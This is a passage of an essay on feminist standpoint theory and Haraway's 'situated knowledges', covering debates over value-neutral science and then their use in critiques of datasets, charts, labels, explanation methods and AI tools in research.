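"All knowledge is situated" sounds like a universal claim. If it comes from no particular position, it refutes itself. If it comes from a particular position, people in other positions may wonder why it should apply to them.

Harding accepts that standpoint theory is itself situated. It emerged at a particular time, she writes, and better theories will no doubt replace it (p. 60). In a note she says that it depends, among other things, on a culture that values science and progress, and on enough social mobility for some marginalized people to see what those at the centre do and be heard there. She doubts that a totalitarian society would produce such a theory.

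This is candid, and the logical problem is smaller than it looks, because a claim made from one place can be about every place. Someone standing in Delaware can truthfully say that everybody on Earth is standing somewhere. If "situated" means only that all inquiry starts from somebody's life, the claim is consistent and very likely true. If it means that what counts as a good reason always depends on social position, then the reasons for believing the claim depend on social position too, and Ashton's problem returns. Few feminist epistemologists need the second version to hold for everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they do not claim that gender affects people's knowledge that 2 + 2 = 4 or that water quenches thirst.

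### Knowing one's own position

By the 1990s many researchers were describing their own race, class and gender in their publications. In "Situating Knowledges" (1997) the British geographer Gillian Rose used Haraway's argument to criticise this habit, which she called "transparent reflexivity". Researchers who practise it assume that they can clearly see their own motives, the whole structure of power around them and their own place in it. To do so, they would need a complete view of society from above that includes themselves, which is another form of the god trick. Rose thought researchers would do better to admit how uncertain they are about themselves and their effect on the people they study.

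Rose was right about the habit, and the same difficulty arises in work on datasets, where people also publish statements of position. The objection is weaker against Haraway, who had already denied that people have direct access to themselves. Harding can answer it too, because she is concerned with the assumptions of whole communities and writes that "personal fingerprints are not the problem" her theory addresses (p. 63). She also holds that the most critical study of scientists has to start from the lives of people those scientists have marginalized, so she doesn't rely on scientists to describe themselves. This doesn't require scientists to have complete self-knowledge, but they do need critics who are willing to tell them things and whom they can't easily ignore.

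### The case for value-neutral science

Critics from outside the field, including Susan Haack, Paul Gross and Norman Levitt, accused feminist epistemologists of confusing facts with values and letting politics limit which conclusions they would accept. Defenders called this a gross misreading. The accusation does mostly misdescribe Harding and Haraway, but there is a better argument behind it.

A defender of neutral science can accept that scientists have politics, as long as they judge theories impartially. Hugh Lacey defines impartiality as the principle that only a theory's relation to the evidence gives grounds for accepting it. A researcher may get a hypothesis from feminism, religion or a dream, but still has to test it. On this view, Kohlberg's critics had a good case because a study of boys can't show how girls reason, which a person of any politics can see. *Feminist Philosophy of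 Science* similarly argues that the value-free ideal itself can justify Margrit Eichler's guidelines for screening sexism out of research. And if scientists give up the ideal, they have weaker grounds for criticizing a cigarette company whose interests have shaped its findings.

Harding considered a mild version of this position, in which scientists would improve their methods and keep aiming for neutrality. She replied that all results will still be influenced by the time in which they were produced, and that it would be odd to ask researchers to reorganise social life for the sake of neutrality. These are good reasons to think nobody will ever be completely neutral, but they don't show that neutrality is the wrong aim. A surveyor can't measure a field perfectly but still wants the true area. Harding's phrase for better research, "less partial and distorted", suggests she wanted something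 similar.

Feminist empiricists have stronger replies. They point out that evidence supports a theory only together with background assumptions. Sixteenth-century astronomers failed to observe stellar parallax, the slight shift in a star's position that a moving Earth should produce. Some took this as evidence that the Earth stands still, and others as evidence that the stars are very far away. The empiricists argue that if the evidence leaves such a choice open, no rule of method forbids scientists from choosing assumptions that fit their values. But astronomers measured the shift in the 1830s, which suggests that it is sometimes better to wait for evidence than to choose assumptions on political grounds.

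The argument from inductive risk is harder to answer. How much evidence scientists need before accepting a claim depends partly on what happens if they are wrong. Doctors running a drug trial may stop early and accept a result on weaker statistics than usual if the effect is dramatic and patients would suffer from the delay. They are then using a value to help decide whether to accept a claim, which Lacey's principle seems to rule out. A defender of the principle could tell the doctors to report the probabilities and let others decide. That would work for some decisions, but the doctors would still have to decide when their data are good enough to report.

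### Where the debate stands

Alison Wylie found in *Why Standpoint Matters* that by 2003 the participants in a very quarrelsome debate agreed that a workable standpoint theory must not assume that women, or any other group, share a fixed essence, or that oppressed people automatically know better. Wylie doubted that any standpoint theorist had ever held either view. Haraway's warning that seeing from below is not easily learned has become part of the theory. Writers have repeated it so often that, as Hundleby notes, the philosopher Sharon Crasnow named it the "achievement thesis".

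Some people still have an advantage in understanding some subjects. Wylie illustrates it with *Blanche on the Lam*, a detective novel by Barbara Neely about a black domestic worker in North Carolina. Blanche's rich white employers talk in front of her as if she weren't there. She works out who committed a murder because she hears them talk, empties their rubbish, checks what she notices against what other domestic workers know, and has no stake in believing the family's account of itself. Because the story is fiction, it shows only how the advantage might work. Wylie also says the advantage has limits, since workers in a Mexican border factory may know exactly how managers get more work out of them but lack the information to explain why the company moved the factory there from West Virginia.

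Several philosophers have tried to make the advantage specific enough to test. Miriam Solomon links a feminist standpoint to traits that psychologists associate with creative thinking. Laura Ruetsche suggests that it may involve a trained ability to recognise certain kinds of evidence, such as social interactions among primates. Kristen Intemann applies the claim to research communities and expects them to do better, at least in some contexts, when they include members of marginalized groups. Evidence could count against these claims, which makes them better than the general claim that the oppressed understand more, but so far they rest more on philosophical argument than on data.

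Some critics think that the theory gave up too much to reach this position. *The self undermining of feminist standpoint theory* (2025), an essay on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, argues that standpoint theory got its plausibility from Marx's materialism, and that Hartsock herself gradually moved away from it. The objection has some merit. Hartsock's original argument explained why a certain kind of work should teach people certain things, and "marginalized" is a much vaguer word than "worker". A good record of reliability could justify trusting a standpoint without any such explanation, but someone would have to compile that record.

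Harding died in 2025. Braidotti, Bracke and van der Tuin view the same history more favourably in *In Memoriam*. They trace a feminist materialism back to Harding and say that her discussions with Haraway laid the foundations for a "materially grounded" scientific method. By "material" they mean bodies and places more than labour, so they and the blog's author are partly discussing different things. They also recall how often Harding had to insist that a standpoint is more than an identity claim.

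The editors of the 2026 French edition of Haraway's essay have the same complaint about "situated knowledges", comparing the phrase to a virus that has mutated as it spread from one organism to another. They also have a new use in mind for it, as a name for ecological knowledge that belongs to particular living places.

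## The argument applied to data and AI since the 1990s

Haraway's essay reached computing in the 1990s, at first as an argument about who is responsible for a design. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, saw that engineers often built systems for people elsewhere whose work they hardly knew. She called this "design from nowhere" and proposed "located accountability" instead. Following Haraway, she argued that designers' limited view does not excuse them, because seeing from a particular position makes them personally responsible for what they see. To build systems that work, they also need to know about the places where people will use them.

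Alison Adam asked a related question about artificial intelligence in *Artificial Knowing* (1998). One of her main examples was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project, begun in 1984, to give computers common sense. Its staff typed in the facts and rules that everybody is supposed to know. Adam asked who "everybody" was, and argued that a small group of professionals had assumed that what was obvious to them was obvious to everyone. Because the staff entered Cyc's knowledge by hand, a critic could at least ask who had written it. That is much harder when the knowledge comes from millions of people who never knew they were contributing.

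### Charts without makers

In *Data Feminism* (2020), Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein introduced Haraway's critique of the god trick to people who work with data. They argue that a standard chart, with its clean lines and a source note at the bottom, has no visible maker, so readers tend to feel they are seeing the facts themselves, even though somebody decided what to count and what to leave out. They want chart makers to keep making charts, but to say who they are and where the numbers came from. Practical manuals such as *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) now cite the book.

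In one of their cases, the news site FiveThirtyEight charted a steep rise in kidnappings in Nigeria in 2014, after the militant group Boko Haram abducted schoolgirls from Chibok. The figures came from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports, so the chart showed reports of kidnappings rather than kidnappings, and one abduction could appear many times if many newspapers covered it. A statistician would object to this without needing feminist theory. Haraway's argument adds a plausible reason why people make the mistake, because a database with worldwide coverage and no obvious author doesn't seem to need questioning.

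Jill Walker Rettberg, a media scholar in Bergen, built directly on Haraway in a 2020 analysis of Strava, an app that uses GPS to record runs and bicycle rides. She followed the same data through four settings.

| Setting | People recorded | Missing | Audience | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own app | One runner or cyclist, with others for comparison | Sleep, air temperature, trips without the tracker | The user, friends and people on the same routes | Training and competing |
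| Global Heatmap, a public map | All users who share their trips, merged | Non-users, private trips and private zones | Anyone with a web browser | Marketing and a sense of community |
| Strava Metro, a dashboard for cities | Users in one city, without names | Non-users, and the riders' age, sex and income | Planners who buy access | Planning cycle lanes |
| Route data for software | Traces of many trips | People who don't use the app | Mostly machines | Directing vehicles, timing traffic lights |

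Strava's Heatmap draws exercise routes as glowing lines on a black Earth. It resembles NASA's pictures of the planet at night, which are composites of satellite images taken months apart. Europe and North America are bright, while Africa and the Middle East are mostly dark because few people there use Strava. Since the map seems to show humanity in general, the darkness is easy to read as an absence of people. In 2018 Nathan Ruser, a 20-year-old Australian student, noticed that some bright spots in the dark part of the map traced American military bases. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK then identified individual European soldiers from their running routes.

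Leaving people out of data matters more when a city relies on it, but Rettberg reports evidence that a skewed sample can still show which streets are busy. In Victoria, Canada, 77% of Strava's users were men. Researchers nevertheless found a linear relationship between the app's data and manual counts at the same places and times, with about 51 cyclists on the street for each one on Strava. A campaign group in Glasgow, where 82% of users were men, also found a close match between the app's data and roadside surveys.

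But somebody had to stand at the roadside and count to find this out, and the ratio from Victoria may not hold elsewhere. In Johannesburg, researchers reported that only 20% of rides were commutes, but they didn't consider that Strava's users are richer than most cyclists. Even a perfect count covers only the people who already ride, so planners can't use it to learn who stays at home because the road is frightening.

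Rettberg also noticed that the data affect people differently in each setting. A cyclist who sees a disappointing graph may train harder. If the city moves a cycle lane, cyclists change their route without seeing the data behind the decision. Her account of the fourth setting is the most speculative, because she relied on technical papers about what such data could do and didn't observe a system in use.

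### Whose judgement the labels record

Many machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Alex Hanna and Emily Denton, examined how computer vision researchers describe making collections of such examples. The three sampled 114 publications describing datasets from a collection of about 500 datasets. They concluded that the makers favoured efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over positionality, and work on models over work on data. Like Haraway, they reject a view from nowhere. Their evidence is about documentation, and a paper that doesn't mention who labelled the pictures doesn't prove that nobody thought about it. But without that information, outsiders can't tell whose judgement they are relying on.

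In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) tried to measure whose judgements dataset labels and models reflected. On a website for online experiments, 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries gave 16,299 ratings of 300 descriptions of conduct, such as telling a woman what to do, and 300 statements that might be hate speech. The researchers averaged each group's ratings of each item and compared the averages with the dataset labels and the answers of several models. They used Pearson's r, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they have no linear relation.

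The answers OpenAI's GPT-4 gave on the descriptions of conduct had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings of people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries. The correlation was 0.47 for both Latin America and the African-Islamic group of countries. Among volunteers in the United States, it was 0.70 for White people and 0.57 for Black people. The paper concludes that the datasets and models agree best with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. But "Western" isn't quite right for GPT-4, because the correlation for Confucian countries was also 0.74, higher than the 0.67 for Protestant Europe.

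Some of the gap may be noise. People from English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 of these ratings, or about 28 per item, while Latin Americans supplied 281, fewer than one per item. An average of 28 ratings is much steadier than a single rating, which alone tends to raise the correlation. The number of ratings can't explain the whole gap, though, because the Confucian group supplied only 528. The researchers also chose conduct because people disagree about it, so the groups probably look further apart than they would on everyday questions.

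Pearson's r also ignores constant differences, which matters for Harding's argument about shared bias. If a model rated every action exactly one point more harshly than a group did, r would still be 1, so a bias like the anthropologists' 15 points wouldn't show up.

*NLPositionality* doesn't cite Haraway and bears on her claim only indirectly. It compares models with the average opinions of groups, which are perspectives rather than standpoints in Hartsock's sense. The paper says it assumes that positionality "can be characterized, fixed, and quantified", which is close to the assumption that Rose criticised. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since 2023, so nobody can infer from these figures which groups today's models agree with.

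The dispute about labels continues in machine learning, where researchers score a model against answers they call the "ground truth". A 2026 paper is titled *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*. Haraway thinks laboratory organisms are both constructed and real, so she would probably agree that ground truths are human constructions but object to contrasting them with objective truth.

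### What counts as accurate

Anyone who calls a dataset biased seems to be comparing it with a correct one, and critics of neutrality have to explain where the correct one comes from. In the study by Santy and colleagues, Asian, Black and Latino volunteers called a short joke about a "yellow man" hate speech, while White volunteers were on average unsure. A correlation can show which group agrees with the dataset's label, but not which group is right.

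Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, use Haraway and Harding to question the standard of accuracy itself. They discuss methods that explain a model by giving each input a number for how much it matters. A common one goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman. It shuffles the values of one input and measures how much worse the predictions become:

importance = accuracy with the real values − accuracy with the shuffled values

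Suppose a bank's model is right for 90% of past loan applicants, and for 82% after somebody shuffles the applicants' incomes among them. Income then has an importance of 8 percentage points. This number is more useful to an engineer who wants better predictions than to a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. It also depends on treating the bank's records as the truth. If the records show which loans managers approved in the past, the model counts as accurate whenever it agrees with the managers.

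Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that accurate prediction became the overriding virtue partly through historical accident. Other statisticians disagreed with Breiman at the time, and the field could have followed them. Hancox-Li and Kumar make a similar point about SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, whose creators hope that its principles are desirable for explanations in general. In one user study, SHAP did little to help data scientists spot obvious problems in their data, but in another, its explanations fitted human intuition well. People therefore have to ask what an explanation is for before they can say whether it is good.

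Accuracy still matters, and Hancox-Li and Kumar don't say otherwise. They agree with Harding that people can call one view "less false" than another without claiming to possess the truth. This works well where an independent check exists, as with the manual counts of cyclists. It is harder with the joke, because there is no such check and the reactions of the people it insults are part of the evidence.

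In *Explaining the ghosts*, Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023) cite Haraway and argue that an explanation of an AI system should cover not just the model but also the badly paid people who label its data and maintain it. In *Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design* (2023), the same researchers describe workshops in which they used situated knowledge as a design exercise. Participants asked themselves which communities they felt accountable to. The participants were designing speculative systems, so the workshops can't show whether the exercise improves real ones.

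Both papers explain situated knowledge as the view that no knowledge is universal, objective or neutral. Haraway, however, argued that objectivity means situated knowledge. The difference matters in practice because a designer who learns only that nothing is objective has a reason to distrust every dataset but no reason to prefer one to another.

### Machines that interpret what they see

Ye (2024), in *And Then the Hammer Broke*, argues that Haraway's account of instruments no longer fits machine vision. Her telescopes and microscopes supplied images that people turned into knowledge. The god trick happened when people forgot the instrument and thought they were seeing the thing itself. Modern systems also interpret the images. An astronomer, for example, can use a model that identifies the objects in a patch of sky without first looking at a picture of it. In Ye's view, people who once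 played god with their instruments now treat the model as a god.

Ye is hopeful about this, because machines are bad at the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere. Early researchers wrote rules by hand for recognising a house or a dog, but the rules failed because houses and dogs vary too much. The field then turned to large datasets, which the computer scientists Li Fei-Fei and Ranjay Krishna say need scale, diversity and quality. Ye concludes that engineers trying to see everything have "more or less" arrived at Haraway's insight that objectivity is built from partial perspectives. Ye's title alludes to Heidegger's carpenter, who notices the hammer only when it breaks. Similarly, people who build a weapon to recognise an "enemy" have to collect and label pictures of enemies, which may make them think about what they are doing.

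Ye is right that the machine now does more of the interpreting. A false-colour picture of Uranus leaves its viewers something to interpret, while a system that outputs the word "enemy" leaves them much less. But the contrast with 1988 is overstated, since Haraway already held that every eye and camera selects and translates. The comparison between diverse data and partial perspectives also leaves out criticism. In Haraway's account, people with different views criticise each other, whereas a dataset usually just pools their views. Pooling the results from the two teams of anthropologists produced another wrong number, but the difference between the teams was helpful. Santy and colleagues recommend publishing each annotator's labels separately instead of settling disagreements by majority vote, which would at least preserve such differences.

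Ye's hope also depends on people seeing the work that goes into a dataset. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* is a critical history of ImageNet, the huge collection of labelled pictures whose creation Li led. It traces how the texts around ImageNet treat the accumulation of ever more data, the construction of meaning by computation, and the hiding of some of the labour. If that labour is hidden, people who buy the finished system may have no occasion to reflect, even though those who label the pictures may have plenty.

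### Adding people to the data

Critics often respond to a skewed dataset by asking for more data about the people it leaves out. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) pointed out that researchers had paid much more attention to who appears in datasets than to why people made them and whose values guided the choices. In an example from Ye, facial recognition in New York's prisons wrongly matched prisoners' relatives with people barred from visiting, especially often when the relatives were Black or Brown. Adding more Black and Brown faces to the training data might reduce the errors. Critics shouldn't dismiss that improvement, which would matter a great deal to relatives wrongly turned away. But it wouldn't settle whether prisons should scan visitors at all, and a more accurate system might make officials more eager to scan them.

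*The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful* (2024), a study of bias in the open-ended writing of language models, draws on Haraway to argue that more data is unlikely to make models fairer unless people also think about how the data represent their subjects. But it nearly reverses her use of "disembodied." For Haraway, the disembodied view belongs to powerful people who don't admit to having a position. In the study, the "disembodied" perspectives are the ones missing from the training data. Both problems are real but need different remedies. People whom the data leave out may need a way to be included or to refuse inclusion, while the people who built the model need to say who they are.

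### The illusion of objectivity

Scientists also use AI as an instrument, and some hope that it will be less subjective than they are. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, warned against this hope in a 2024 article in *Nature*, "Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research". They describe an "illusion of objectivity", the false belief that an AI tool has no standpoint or that it can represent every standpoint. They argue that the tool carries the standpoints of its training data and its developers. The two forms of the illusion correspond closely to the god trick and its relativist twin.

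Both forms of the god trick can arise when researchers use language models in place of human participants, a practice the article discusses. A psychologist might trust the model because it has no age, race or salary, or because it can answer as a Peruvian farmer and then as a nurse in Leeds. Either way, the answers depend on what people happened to write about farmers and nurses, and on how a company trained the model.

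Messeri and Crockett worry most that many laboratories will adopt the same tools and so share the same blind spots. Repeating each other's studies wouldn't reveal these, for the reason Harding gave. They warn of the illusion but don't measure how many scientists are under it. Human participants and reviewers have standpoints too, and a researcher who knows a model's bias and checks its answers against people's may do good work with it.

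A defender of language models could go further and say that they provide what Haraway asked for, many partial perspectives in one conversation. A chatbot will argue a landlord's side of a dispute and then the tenant's. This can help a reader who has never rented a home notice a problem they would otherwise have missed, which is close to Harding's advice about where to start thinking. But the chatbot will argue either side on request and loses nothing if its case is false, whereas a tenant who says that her roof leaks can show people the leak and has to live with it if they don't believe her.

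A library also contains opposing views, but its books have authors who can answer for what they wrote, whereas the text a model produces has no such author. Only the people who trained the model or put it to use can answer for that text, and only if they disclose the training data and correct the model when others show that it is wrong.
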